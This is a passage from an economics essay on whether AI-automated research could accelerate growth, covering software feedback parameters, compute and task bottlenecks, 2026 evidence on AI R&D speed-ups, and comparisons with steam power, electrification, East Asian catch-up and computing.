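Nobody has measured β well for software. Software has no counterpart to the long record of transistor counts, and much of the research effort takes place inside private companies. The next table shows how much the outcome depends on β. In the table's scenario, AI does all the research, computing power stays fixed, and the efficiency of AI software initially doubles every nine months, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu report for computer vision.

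| β for software | Software efficiency after 3 years (start = 1) | Time to double after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 57 | 4 months |
| 1 | 16 | 9 months |
| 1.25 | 8 | 15 months |

With β = 0.8, the equation reaches a singularity after 5.4 years, while with β = 1.25 progress keeps slowing. But progress is still fast on all three paths after three years, and an economist with noisy data could easily confuse a β of 0.8 with one of 1.25.

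### Scarce computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power to test ideas by training models, so even a million digital researchers might achieve little without computers for experiments. If research effort were a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights on labour and computing, doubling labour alone would raise effort by only 41%. Software progress could then accelerate on a fixed stock of chips only if software's β was below 0.5.

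If labour and computing are complements in research, there is also a limit to how much adding labour alone can speed up progress, given by the same formula as for infinite productivity in part of the economy. If each earns half of research spending and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, unlimited research labour would only double the pace of progress. If σ is 0.7, the pace would increase fivefold.

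Buying more chips relaxes this limit. The economic loop in Davidson and colleagues' model does this, as higher output funds further research. Software feedback can complete a cycle within weeks, but hardware feedback has to wait for chip factories that take years to build, so the two need not accelerate together.

### When tasks are complements

The condition adds up fixed shares of tasks, which suits the Cobb-Douglas case. If tasks are complements, the ones AI performs become less important as AI labour grows. Suppose that AI performs 20% of the tasks in hardware research, that σ is 0.5 and that each task initially gets the same amount of labour. A 1% rise in AI labour then raises research effort by 0.2%, just enough to reach the threshold. After AI labour has grown tenfold, a further 1% rise increases research effort by only 0.024%. The sum in the condition has then fallen from 1 to 0.12,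 so the acceleration ends.

Continued automation can prevent this. In the same example, 1% more AI labour would still raise research effort by 0.2% if AI did 44% of the tasks once its labour had grown tenfold and 71% of them once it had grown a hundredfold. Davidson and colleagues therefore say that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

The proviso is demanding. When tasks are complementary, growth keeps accelerating only if AI takes over tasks nearly as fast as its own labour multiplies, whether the initial threshold is 13% or 20% of the work. The last few tasks may be the hardest, and if AI can never do some of them, the acceleration ends however low the initial threshold was. Jones and Tonetti's simulations, which include weak links from the start, show much slower growth for this reason.

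### The pace of AI research in 2026

Recent evidence comes from inside AI companies, where the first of these loops should appear. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined research at Anthropic for 11 weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

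The estimate is imprecise, since different ways of analysing the benchmarks give speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

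*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers what this means for the feedback loop, which it splits into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Tom Davidson, who is also the lead author of the paper on innovation networks, thinks the first step is much stronger than he used to believe, because a modest improvement in the models produced a large increase in useful labour.

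Davidson has changed his mind only slightly on the second step. If AI labour nearly doubled the pace without faster growth in computing, then computing cannot be as tight a limit as the most pessimistic view holds. If the ceiling were a doubling, as in the example with σ = 0.5, the pace would already be close to it. But the evidence does not rule out a ceiling at several times today's pace. Davidson adds that some new algorithms may work only at larger scales, so researchers could not discover them without more computing power. He concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

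Another clue is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speedup at four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's later work.

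This does not mean that AI research is running seven times faster. According to the same report, two broad indexes of what models can do show no matching break in trend. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss covers only the first stage of training. Most of the recent gains in ability came from the second stage, in which models learn by trial and error. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that OpenAI had only a small sample of text to test on.

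That long flat stretch suggests a simpler explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. If so, the steep section of the curve reflects a backlog of research, and the rate should fall again once that backlog has been used.

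Anthropic's speed-up may have a similar explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that three of four measures of AI ability began to rise faster around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of notes, the blogger nostalgebraist argued after METR's report that reasoning models doubled the speed of OpenAI's progress in 2024, and that Anthropic may have had the same one-time gain a year later. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI assistance mattered more in late 2025.

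If the speedup was a one-time gain, progress in 2027 should continue at the new, faster pace without accelerating further. If AI is taking over more of the research each month, progress should keep accelerating, even if β is well above 1, because rising automation itself adds research effort. The value of β will become clear only once AI does nearly all the research and its share can no longer rise. If progress still accelerates then without faster growth in computing power, β for software is probably below 1.

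## Industrialisation and electrification as comparisons

Steam power and electricity changed how people made almost everything, so economists often study them to estimate the effects of AI. In both cases productivity growth rose, but only decades after the key inventions. Even then, output per hour in the leading economy never grew much faster than 3% a year. The economies that grew faster for decades, in East Asia and postwar Europe, were catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere.

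### Britain's slow acceleration

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, the same year Richard Arkwright patented a water-powered spinning machine. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley sharply cut the earlier estimates of British growth, which had led economists to think that growth took off within a few decades. The earlier estimates gave the fast-growing cotton industry far too much weight and used an unsuitable price index to adjust for inflation. *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) compares the old and current figures.

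| Period | GDP growth, old estimate | GDP growth, current estimate | TFP growth, old estimate | TFP growth, current estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.32% | 0.29% |
| 1800–1830 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 1.45% | 0.37% |
| 1830–1860 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 1.01% | 0.71% |

Wages and profits provide an independent check on estimates of TFP growth. When TFP grows, the extra output becomes somebody's income, so TFP growth should equal the average growth of real wages, returns on capital and land rents, weighted by their income shares. Antràs and Voth (2003) used this method in *Factor Prices* and also found slow TFP growth. Real wages rose so little that TFP could hardly have risen fast.

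British TFP growth during industrialisation peaked almost a century after Watt's steam engine patent. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, estimates that it was 1.34% a year between 1856 and 1873, then fell to 0.68% a year over the next four decades.

Growth was slow at first because the new machines affected only a small part of the economy. From 1780 to 1860, TFP grew by 1.9% a year in cotton textiles, or about 4.5-fold overall, but by only 0.5% a year in the whole economy, or 1.5-fold. Cotton supplied about a quarter of the economy-wide growth, which implies that its average weight in economy-wide TFP was about 7%. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13% of workers, while farming and most services had changed little.

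British cotton firms could also sell more cloth abroad as its price fell, so the industry grew large instead of shrinking as a share of the economy. A worldwide wave of automation would not have this advantage, because the world as a whole cannot expand by taking foreign markets.

Steam took even longer to raise productivity much. The next table, from *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020), shows how much steam added to British labour productivity growth.

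| Period | Steam's contribution, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.31 |

In 1830 Britain's steam engines supplied about 165,000 horsepower in total. Their weight in Hulten's theorem was only 1.7%, so improvements in them barely affected GDP. Early engines burned so much coal that many firms did without them. High-pressure engines, which used less coal and also drove railways and steamships, became common only after 1850. A forecast based on steam's contribution in 1830 would therefore have missed nearly all of its effect.

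Measured TFP may also leave out part of the new technology's effect. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English productivity from wages and population instead of output. They find that it grew 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. But they attribute much of the faster growth in output to the falling importance of land. Once people could burn coal in steam engines, they no longer needed land to produce most of their energy, so the fixed supply of land, which had limited the economy for centuries, limited it less. Sturgill and Giedeman (2016), in *Factor Shares, Economic Growth, and the Industrial Revolution*, similarly argue that technical progress can change the income shares themselves, which standard TFP calculations are not designed to capture.

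### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels wrote that England's industrialists were growing rich while workers stayed poor. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found support for this in the national figures. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the average real wage by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

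Allen explains both phases with a version of the Solow model in which only capitalists and landowners save. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, is about 0.2, so extra labour is of little use without extra capital. After 1800, technical progress raised the effectiveness of labour by 1.3% a year, up from 0.4%, while the population also grew fast. The additional effective labour needed mills, machines and city housing, so capital became scarce and the profit rate rose from about 10% to more than 20%. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their growing profits, and investment rose from 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the middle of the nineteenth century, the capital stock had caught up, and wages began to rise with productivity.

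This is a historical example of the race between technology and capital accumulation that Korinek and Suh describe. Allen set the model's parameters to match the income shares of 1770 and 1860, so its fit in those years is expected. Better evidence for the model is that it also reproduces the timing of the changes between those years and, more roughly, the decades after 1860.

The same mechanism could have much larger effects if productivity grew very fast. Suppose an economy has a constant workforce, capital earns a third of income, and technology has long made labour 2% more effective each year. Automation then raises that rate to 10%. At first the capital stock still grows by only 2% a year, so capital per unit of effective labour shrinks by 8% a year. Each 1% fall holds wages back by 1/(3σ)%, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

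| σ between capital and labour | Initial growth of output per worker | Initial growth of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 4.7% |
| 0.3 | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | 7.3% | −3.3% |

With Allen's value of 0.2, wages would fall even while output per worker grew by more than 7% a year, then recover as investment increased. Rich economies today invest about twice as large a share of output as Britain did in the 1830s, which would help, but they would have a much bigger gap to close. Automation also spreads machines over more tasks, so capital could be scarcer than this example assumes.

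### The dispute over wages and income shares

Economic historians disagree about how large the pause was and whether capital owners gained at workers' expense. The next table shows the competing estimates for 1780 to 1840, most of which Crafts collects.

| Series | Rise from 1780 to 1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer data | 38% |
| Real wage, as quoted by Allen | 12% |
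| Real wage, using Allen's own price index | 18% |
| Real earnings, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real earnings, Gregory Clark | 47% |
| Wages relative to the price of British output, Crafts | 44% |

Crafts calculates that Allen's method should have given 39% for output per worker instead of 46%, close to the newer figure. He also argues that Allen used the wrong real wage to calculate labour's share, which depends on wages relative to the prices of what workers produce, whereas living standards depend on wages relative to the prices of what they buy. The two measures diverged because Britain exported cotton cloth and other manufactures whose prices were falling quickly. Relative to the price of British output, wages rose slightly more than output per worker.

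In Crafts's figures, labour's share rose from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas in Allen's it fell from 56% to 44%. Capital's share rose from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but landowners' share fell by about as much. Allen's own later study of income by social class favours Crafts on this point, with labour's share at 57% in 1846 and 55% in 1867.

Wage data are also a problem because most series start from daily wages and assume a fixed number of working days. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, instead used payments to workers hired by the year. They conclude that the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the industrial revolution. If so, part of the growth in annual earnings came from longer work rather than better pay. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either their series or Clark's over the other. Allen objects to Clark's price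 index and adds that even Clark's wages show a pause, though a milder one.

Living standards still lagged behind output. In the series Crafts prefers, output per worker rose by 44% from 1770 to 1840, while workers' purchasing power rose by 27%. Workers can therefore fall behind even when labour's share of income is steady, if the goods that become cheaper are not the ones they mostly buy. AI could have a similar effect if it made software and entertainment nearly free while rent and care stayed expensive.

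Population growth explains much of the wage lag in both main accounts. When Allen removes it from his model, the lag almost disappears, because the economy no longer has to equip so many new workers. Bouscasse and colleagues also attribute the lag to population growth, but in their model it held wages down because land was scarce. Crafts calculates that the extra population would have cut real wages by about 25% in earlier centuries. In a later review, *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, Crafts (2021) suggests that slow wage growth may therefore have been a good outcome.

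The averages don't show what happened to people whose work was taken over by machines. Mechanised spinning made yarn plentiful, so demand for handloom weavers rose sharply. Their pay went from 75 pence a week in 1770 to 276 in 1805. Power looms then replaced them, and by 1830 their pay was back to 75 pence. Their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850. In the task model's terms, weaving was a weak link, and weavers earned high wages until machines could do it too.

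*A Primer on Acemoglu, AI and Automation* (Cunningham, 2025) quotes Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who use the weavers as an example of the displacement effect. Other jobs grew meanwhile, and the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. The labour market as a whole adjusted, but this did little to help weavers in 1830.

### Rebuilding factories around electric motors

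Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and power stations were running in New York and London by 1881. But at the turn of the century electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article on the work of the economic historian Paul David. David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* gives the standard explanation for the delay.

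A steam-powered factory had one large engine. As the History News Network describes in its account of David's paper, belts carried the power to every machine, all running at the same speed, and owners stacked the factory on several floors around the engine. The change to electricity then happened in stages:

1. Owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, belts and building. Productivity hardly changed, because the work itself was organised as before.
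2. Engineers gave each machine its own small motor, an arrangement called unit drive. The overhead shafts could then go.
3. Without heavy shafts to support, factories could be lighter and have a single storey. *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a blog post on David's argument, stresses that managers could now put machines in the order in which materials moved through the factory.

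Most of the gain came from the last stage, which required new buildings as well as new motors. If factories last 40 years and owners replace them only when they wear out, only a quarter of factories will have the best layout ten years after everyone has learned it. People also have to discover that layout first. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, a later paper on David's thesis, adds that firms must invest in learning and wait for supporting inventions before productivity rises.

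A standard growth model has no variable for factory layout, so it would treat the first motors as ordinary capital and the later gains as an unexplained rise in total factor productivity (TFP). Crafts and Woltjer's estimates show such a rise in the United States.

| Period | US TFP growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1899–1909 | 0.93% |
| 1909–1919 | 0.64% |
| 1919–1929 | 1.63% |
| 1929–1941 | 1.86% |
| 1948–1960 | 1.98% |
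| 1960–1973 | 2.21% |
| 1973–1989 | 0.48% |

The economic historian Alexander Field, whom Jones and colleagues quote, judged 1929 to 1941 the most technologically progressive period in American history. In these newer figures, which adjust for improvements in the workforce, TFP grew slightly faster in the postwar decades. The 1930s still stand out because TFP grew quickly through a depression. Additional capital added only 0.15 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. Redesigned factories fit this pattern, since they needed less building and equipment for the same output.

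Electrification explains only part of the acceleration, however. Its direct contribution to TFP growth in the 1920s was 0.07 percentage points a year. Including the gains from factory redesign raises this to 0.30, which is 0.24 more than in the first two decades of the century. Overall TFP growth rose by about 0.85 points, so electricity accounts for a little over a quarter of the rise. That share is uncertain because the estimate of the redesign gains comes from comparing industries that adopted motors at different speeds, and those industries may have differed in other ways.

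Crafts and Woltjer put the figure for the 1930s at 0.16 points, excluding gains from redesign. The car, new chemicals and better communications also mattered, but the industries most closely tied to these inventions and to electricity together produced only 38% of TFP growth between 1899 and 1941. The rest came from improvements spread across the economy. These figures do not fit the view that a single great invention drives each era of growth.

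### Catching up in East Asia

Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan come closer to the growth rates that models of rapid automation produce. The next table separates the sources of their growth and compares these economies with others.

| Economy | Growth of output per hour | From capital | From education | From TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 1960–1990 | 4.96% | 3.34 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| South Korea, 1960–1990 | 4.88% | 2.78 | 0.85 | 1.25 |
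| Taiwan, 1960–1990 | 6.14% | 3.08 | 0.59 | 2.47 |
| Japan, 1950–1974 | 7.10% | 2.49 | 0.51 | 4.10 |
| Italy, 1950–1974 | 6.71% | 2.35 | 0.43 | 3.93 |
| United States, 1950–1974 | 2.71% | 0.63 | 0.41 | 1.67 |

Of the first three economies, Taiwan got almost exactly half of its growth from capital, and the other two got more than half. The Solow model implies that such growth cannot last. If Singapore's capital had grown only as fast as its output, its TFP growth of 1.31% would have supported growth in output per hour of about 2% a year.

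Economists have argued over how much TFP contributed to growth. In 1995 Alwyn Young estimated Singapore's TFP growth at 0.2% a year, and Paul Krugman used that work to argue that East Asia had grown mainly by adding inputs. Chang-Tai Hsieh later used wages and returns on capital to estimate it at 1.6%. The standard method also underestimates TFP growth if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is below one and technology saves labour. With σ at 0.6, the correction would add about 0.8 percentage points a year in each of the three economies. Their TFP growth was therefore respectable, but well below that of Italy or Japan in their fastest years.

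Italy and Japan instead grew quickly because they could adopt methods that American firms already used, move workers out of farming and run existing industries more efficiently. One study that Crafts and Woltjer cite finds that in 1960 Italy's TFP was 67% of the American level, mostly because it used its resources less efficiently and only slightly because its technology was worse. These gains were also temporary, and growth slowed as such gaps closed. Japan's TFP growth fell from 4.1% a year to 1.6% between 1974 and 1990.

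East Asia's record is more useful as evidence of how fast an economy can accumulate capital. At the capital weight of 0.35 used in these estimates, Singapore's capital per hour worked grew by about 9.5% a year for 30 years, roughly a fifteenfold rise. Very fast investment can therefore last for decades. But Singapore could buy machines from abroad and sell its products to a much larger world economy. If every country tried to expand at that rate, the world would have to produce all the machines, energy and materials itself.

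### How close the comparison is

AI may spread faster than steam or electricity did. The price of steam power fell very slowly before about 1850, and firms had to buy and install engines to use it, whereas they can often start using AI on equipment they already own. Reorganising work may still take years, as may rebuilding hospitals, factories and power grids.

The difference in scope matters more, because displaced weavers, or at least their children, could move to work that no machine could do, and so could Americans whose jobs disappeared when factories changed. None of these economies came near the point in Korinek and Suh's model at which wages collapse. Steady labour shares in the past are therefore weak evidence about what would happen beyond that point. Crafts also argues that British productivity growth was too slow for the industrial revolution to serve as a precedent for a rapid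 labour-saving shock.

Steam engines and motors also did not do research. They helped inventors indirectly, but people still had to supply the ideas, so the strongest feedback loop in the models of automated research was missing. For such machines, those models would predict that growth rises and later slows, as it did in both countries. This history therefore provides little evidence about machines that can improve their own design.

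If AI is a broad but partial technology like the earlier ones, its effect on growth may be roughly the same size as theirs. Growth in output per hour rose by about 1.8 percentage points in Britain between the early nineteenth century and its peak in 1856–1873, and by about 1.4 points in the United States between the first two decades of the twentieth century and the years after the Second World War. Similar increases today would raise growth from about 2% to between 3% and 4%, possibly after a long delay. Growth of 10% at the frontier would require machines that can do far more of the work, including invention, than any in these episodes.

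## Computing as a comparison

Steam power became cheap slowly, which helps explain why it took so long to raise productivity growth. Computing became cheap much faster. Between the 1970s and the early 2000s, the cost of a calculation fell about four-million-fold, yet American income per person kept growing by about 2% a year. This may mean that even nearly free machines need not speed up growth, or computers may have done too little of the economy's work for the comparison to reveal much about fuller automation.

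### The falling cost of a calculation

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) contains the longest record of computing costs, with data on 253 devices from early calculators to modern computers. Nordhaus measured their speed against that of a person who takes 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. The costs include both buying and running each machine.

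| Period | Speed of a typical machine (person = 1) | How many times cheaper than calculating by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1939 | 18 | 5 |
| 1950–1959 | 118,000 | 6 |
| 1970–1979 | 75 million | 770,000 |
| 1990–1999 | 40 billion | 22 billion |
| 2000–2006 | 840 billion | 3.3 trillion |

Before the 1940s, calculating machines improved by around 3% a year, which Nordhaus thinks was close to the average for the whole economy. Computers of the 1950s were very fast, but they cost so much that a calculation was only six times cheaper than one done by hand. The cost of a calculation halved about every 22 months from 1945 to 1980, and about every 13 months after 1980.

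Raw speed is an imperfect measure of a computer's usefulness. Doubling a processor's speed does not double how fast someone can write a letter, and Nordhaus leaves out both the cost and the benefits of software. But modern computers do things that no early machine could do at any price, so he thinks his figures may understate the progress.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) estimates that computing on ordinary processors became about 100 times cheaper between 2000 and 2022.

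### Solow's paradox and the surge after 1995

American productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s, just as companies were buying more computers. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists still call this Solow's paradox.

The gains from computing arrived in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when US output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year, according to Frey (2026) in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*. Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) date the surge to 1995–2004 and attribute it mainly to the country's role in the world's information technology (IT) industry. Growth then fell to 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

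In growth accounting, computers raise output per hour in two ways. First, TFP grows faster in the industries that make them. If computer manufacturing supplied 2% of the economy's output, the industry's TFP growth of 12.8% a year would add about 0.26 percentage points to economy-wide growth. Second, other industries give each worker more computing power. If computers earn 4% of income and the amount of computing per hour worked grows by 20% a year, that adds 0.8 percentage points.

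Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2000 that the two channels together explained about two-thirds of the one-percentage-point rise in productivity growth during the 1990s. Dale Jorgenson and his co-authors also gave IT a leading role. A 2013 review of this research, quoted by Coyle and Hampton, called it "quite safe to conclude" that IT played a major part in the American acceleration. John Fernald later found that productivity growth slowed before the 2008 recession, mostly in industries that make IT or use it heavily.

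Computing therefore raised growth by about a percentage point for about a decade. It is harder to explain why the effect was no larger and did not last, even though computers kept getting cheaper.

### Computers' share of income

One possible answer is that computers' share of income has fallen. Jones and Tonetti report that in US private business it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms now use far more computing than they did in 2000, but its price has fallen proportionally more than the quantity has risen.

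Jones and Tonetti interpret the fall as evidence that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one. If so, computing can contribute little more unless computers take on new tasks. With σ at 0.3, the weak-link formula implies that unlimited free computing in 2000 would have raised output by only 1.9%.

However, the share fell much less than a σ of 0.3 would imply if computers had done only the tasks they already did in 2000. In that case, a hundredfold fall in the cost of computing would have cut the share from 4.3% to under 0.2%, and a tenfold fall would have cut it to 0.9%. With a fixed set of tasks, the actual share of 3.0% would require a σ between about 0.84 and 0.92.

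Either computing replaces other inputs more easily than Jones and Tonetti assume, or computers kept taking over new tasks, which their model allows. Evidence from the late 1990s favours the second explanation. Computers' share of income rose while their price fell quickly, which cannot happen on a fixed set of tasks if σ is below one. The income share is therefore weaker evidence for a σ as low as 0.3 than it first appears.

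### The productivity J-curve

Another explanation is that firms have to reorganise before computers raise their productivity, as factory owners had to with electric motors. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that this also distorts the statistics, because firms' spending on new methods and training mostly does not count as investment.

Suppose a company's 100 employees produce 100 units a day. The company moves ten of them to redesigning its work around computers, and output falls to 90. The redesign is a valuable asset, but statisticians don't count it, so they record the same number of workers producing less. When the ten return to their old jobs, output rises to 120. The true gain is 20%, but measured productivity rises by a third from its low point. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

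The three economists estimate that counting the hidden investments linked to computers and software would raise the level of US TFP 15.9% above the official figure, according to aleximas (2026) in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a regularly updated research review. If that gap built up over 30 years, TFP grew about 0.5 percentage points a year faster than the official record shows. The slow decades would then look more ordinary, but growth would still be far below the rates in models of rapid automation.

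The J-curve explains a delay better than it explains why the surge ended. The surge may have ended because reorganising a company around computers raises productivity only once. Coyle and Hampton think many firms never managed to reorganise. They cite evidence that only a minority of firms can adopt digital technologies and use them to raise productivity, and conclude that the obstacle is organisation and complementary investment, and that computing power is "in no way the binding constraint".

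Part of their case is that computing kept getting cheaper while productivity growth slowed. According to the abstract, the decline in computing costs slowed only from the mid-2010s. But they estimate that processor costs fell by 36% a year until 2005 and by 19% a year over the next decade, which puts the slowdown earlier. Slower progress in hardware could therefore explain some of the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004, although a decline of 19% a year is still very fast.

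### Quality-adjusted prices

A third explanation is that the statistics missed much of the progress. If this year's $1,000 computer does twice as much as last year's, statisticians should record that the price has halved and real output per machine has doubled. If they miss the improvement, real output appears unchanged.

Coyle and Hampton compare their estimates with the official American price index for semiconductors. The next table converts their logarithmic rates into ordinary percentages. It also includes graphics processors (GPUs), which are now widely used for AI. The GPU data start in 2006.

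| Period | Yearly fall in cost, ordinary processors | Yearly fall in cost, GPUs | Yearly fall in official price index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36% | no data | 6% |
| 2005–2015 | 19% | 28% | 5% |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 17% | 3% |

Mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if statisticians missed more growth after 2004 than before. For ordinary processors, they seem to have missed more in the earlier period, since the gap between the first and last columns was widest before 2005. But the cost of GPUs kept falling quickly after the official index had slowed. A separate index that David Byrne and colleagues built by counting transistors also shows a milder boom in the 1990s and a milder slowdown from the late 2000s.

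The industry's size also limits how much growth these errors could hide. If chips and computers made in the United States account for 2% of GDP, missing a 15% annual fall in their price would hide about 0.3 percentage points of annual GDP growth. Imported computers matter less for measured GDP, because imports are subtracted when it is calculated.

### Yearly reweighting

Even with perfect price data, statisticians have to decide how much weight a fast-growing industry gets in total output. Suppose computers stay at 2% of spending while their price falls by 30% a year, and the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year at constant prices. The quantity of computers then grows by 46% a year.

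| Prices used to value output | GDP growth in year 1 | GDP growth in year 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 prices throughout | 2.9% | 20.3% |
| Year 10 prices throughout | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Prices updated every year | 2.7% | 2.7% |

Every row describes the same economy. Using year 0 prices values every later computer as if it were still scarce and expensive, so computers appear to make up 42% of output after ten years. To avoid this problem, the US Commerce Department switched in 1996 to updating the prices every year and averaging the results from each pair of neighbouring years.

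Yearly reweighting limits how much a boom in one industry can raise measured growth. If AI produced a thousand times as much legal analysis at a thousandth of the price, spending on it would not change, and further increases in output would add to measured growth only in proportion to that spending. For measured GDP to grow by 30% a year, the fast-growing industries would have to make up a large share of all spending.

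Models that combine tasks using σ already allow for this, because the weight of each task changes as it becomes cheaper. Models with a single product do not, so a prediction of 30% growth from one of them implies that people get more of everything they buy, including housing and care.

### American productivity in 2026

Productivity growth has recovered since the slow 2010s. The figures in the next table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, except for the surge.

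| Period | Growth of US output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| 1947 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 1990s and early 2000s | about 3% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

The last figure is the highest since 2020, but it is weak evidence of the trend. Output per hour rose by 1.2% in that quarter, an annual rate of 4.9%, and by about the same amount over the other three quarters of the year combined, an annual rate of 1.6%. The bureau's large revision to the third-quarter figure came mostly from higher output. Productivity in the quarter grew at an annual rate of 8.9% in nonfinancial corporations but fell at a rate of 0.5% in manufacturing.

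AI is not the only plausible cause of rising worker productivity. Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) quotes Matthew Martin of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, who credits heavy investment in equipment and research, and workers staying longer in their jobs and getting better at them.

Building data centres also raises GDP, whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). But much of the hardware is imported. Federal Reserve economists estimate that AI investment added about 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth in late 2025 before subtracting imports, but only 0.14 points after subtracting them, Axios reports.

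### How much of the pickup is due to AI

Most studies find a small effect so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. It also finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Most of its analysis dates from June 2026, so it cannot account for the strong third quarter.

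Industry data show some link between AI use and productivity growth. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) reports that productivity growth rose from 1.2% a year in the 2010s to about 2.5% between late 2022 and mid-2025. Productivity grew about 2 percentage points faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher. This could mean that AI raises productivity or that fast-improving industries adopt it sooner. AI use explains only about 3% of the differences in how much each industry's contribution to national growth changed. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information industry's, even though a smaller share of manufacturers use AI.

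Estimates of the total effect vary widely. The research review by aleximas cites a Penn Wharton Budget Model projection that AI would add 0.01 percentage points to TFP growth in 2025, and a St. Louis Fed calculation that generative AI may have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The St. Louis Fed figure relies on workers' own estimates of the time they save, which can be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

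*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, cites Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama. Furman suggests that AI has added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, or less than 0.1 points a year. He expects productivity growth to settle at around 2.5%, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. The report also quotes Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD, who calculates that TFP was falling in 2026 and sees no AI miracle in the data. Mihov said this in July, before the strong third quarter.

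### The resemblance to the 1990s

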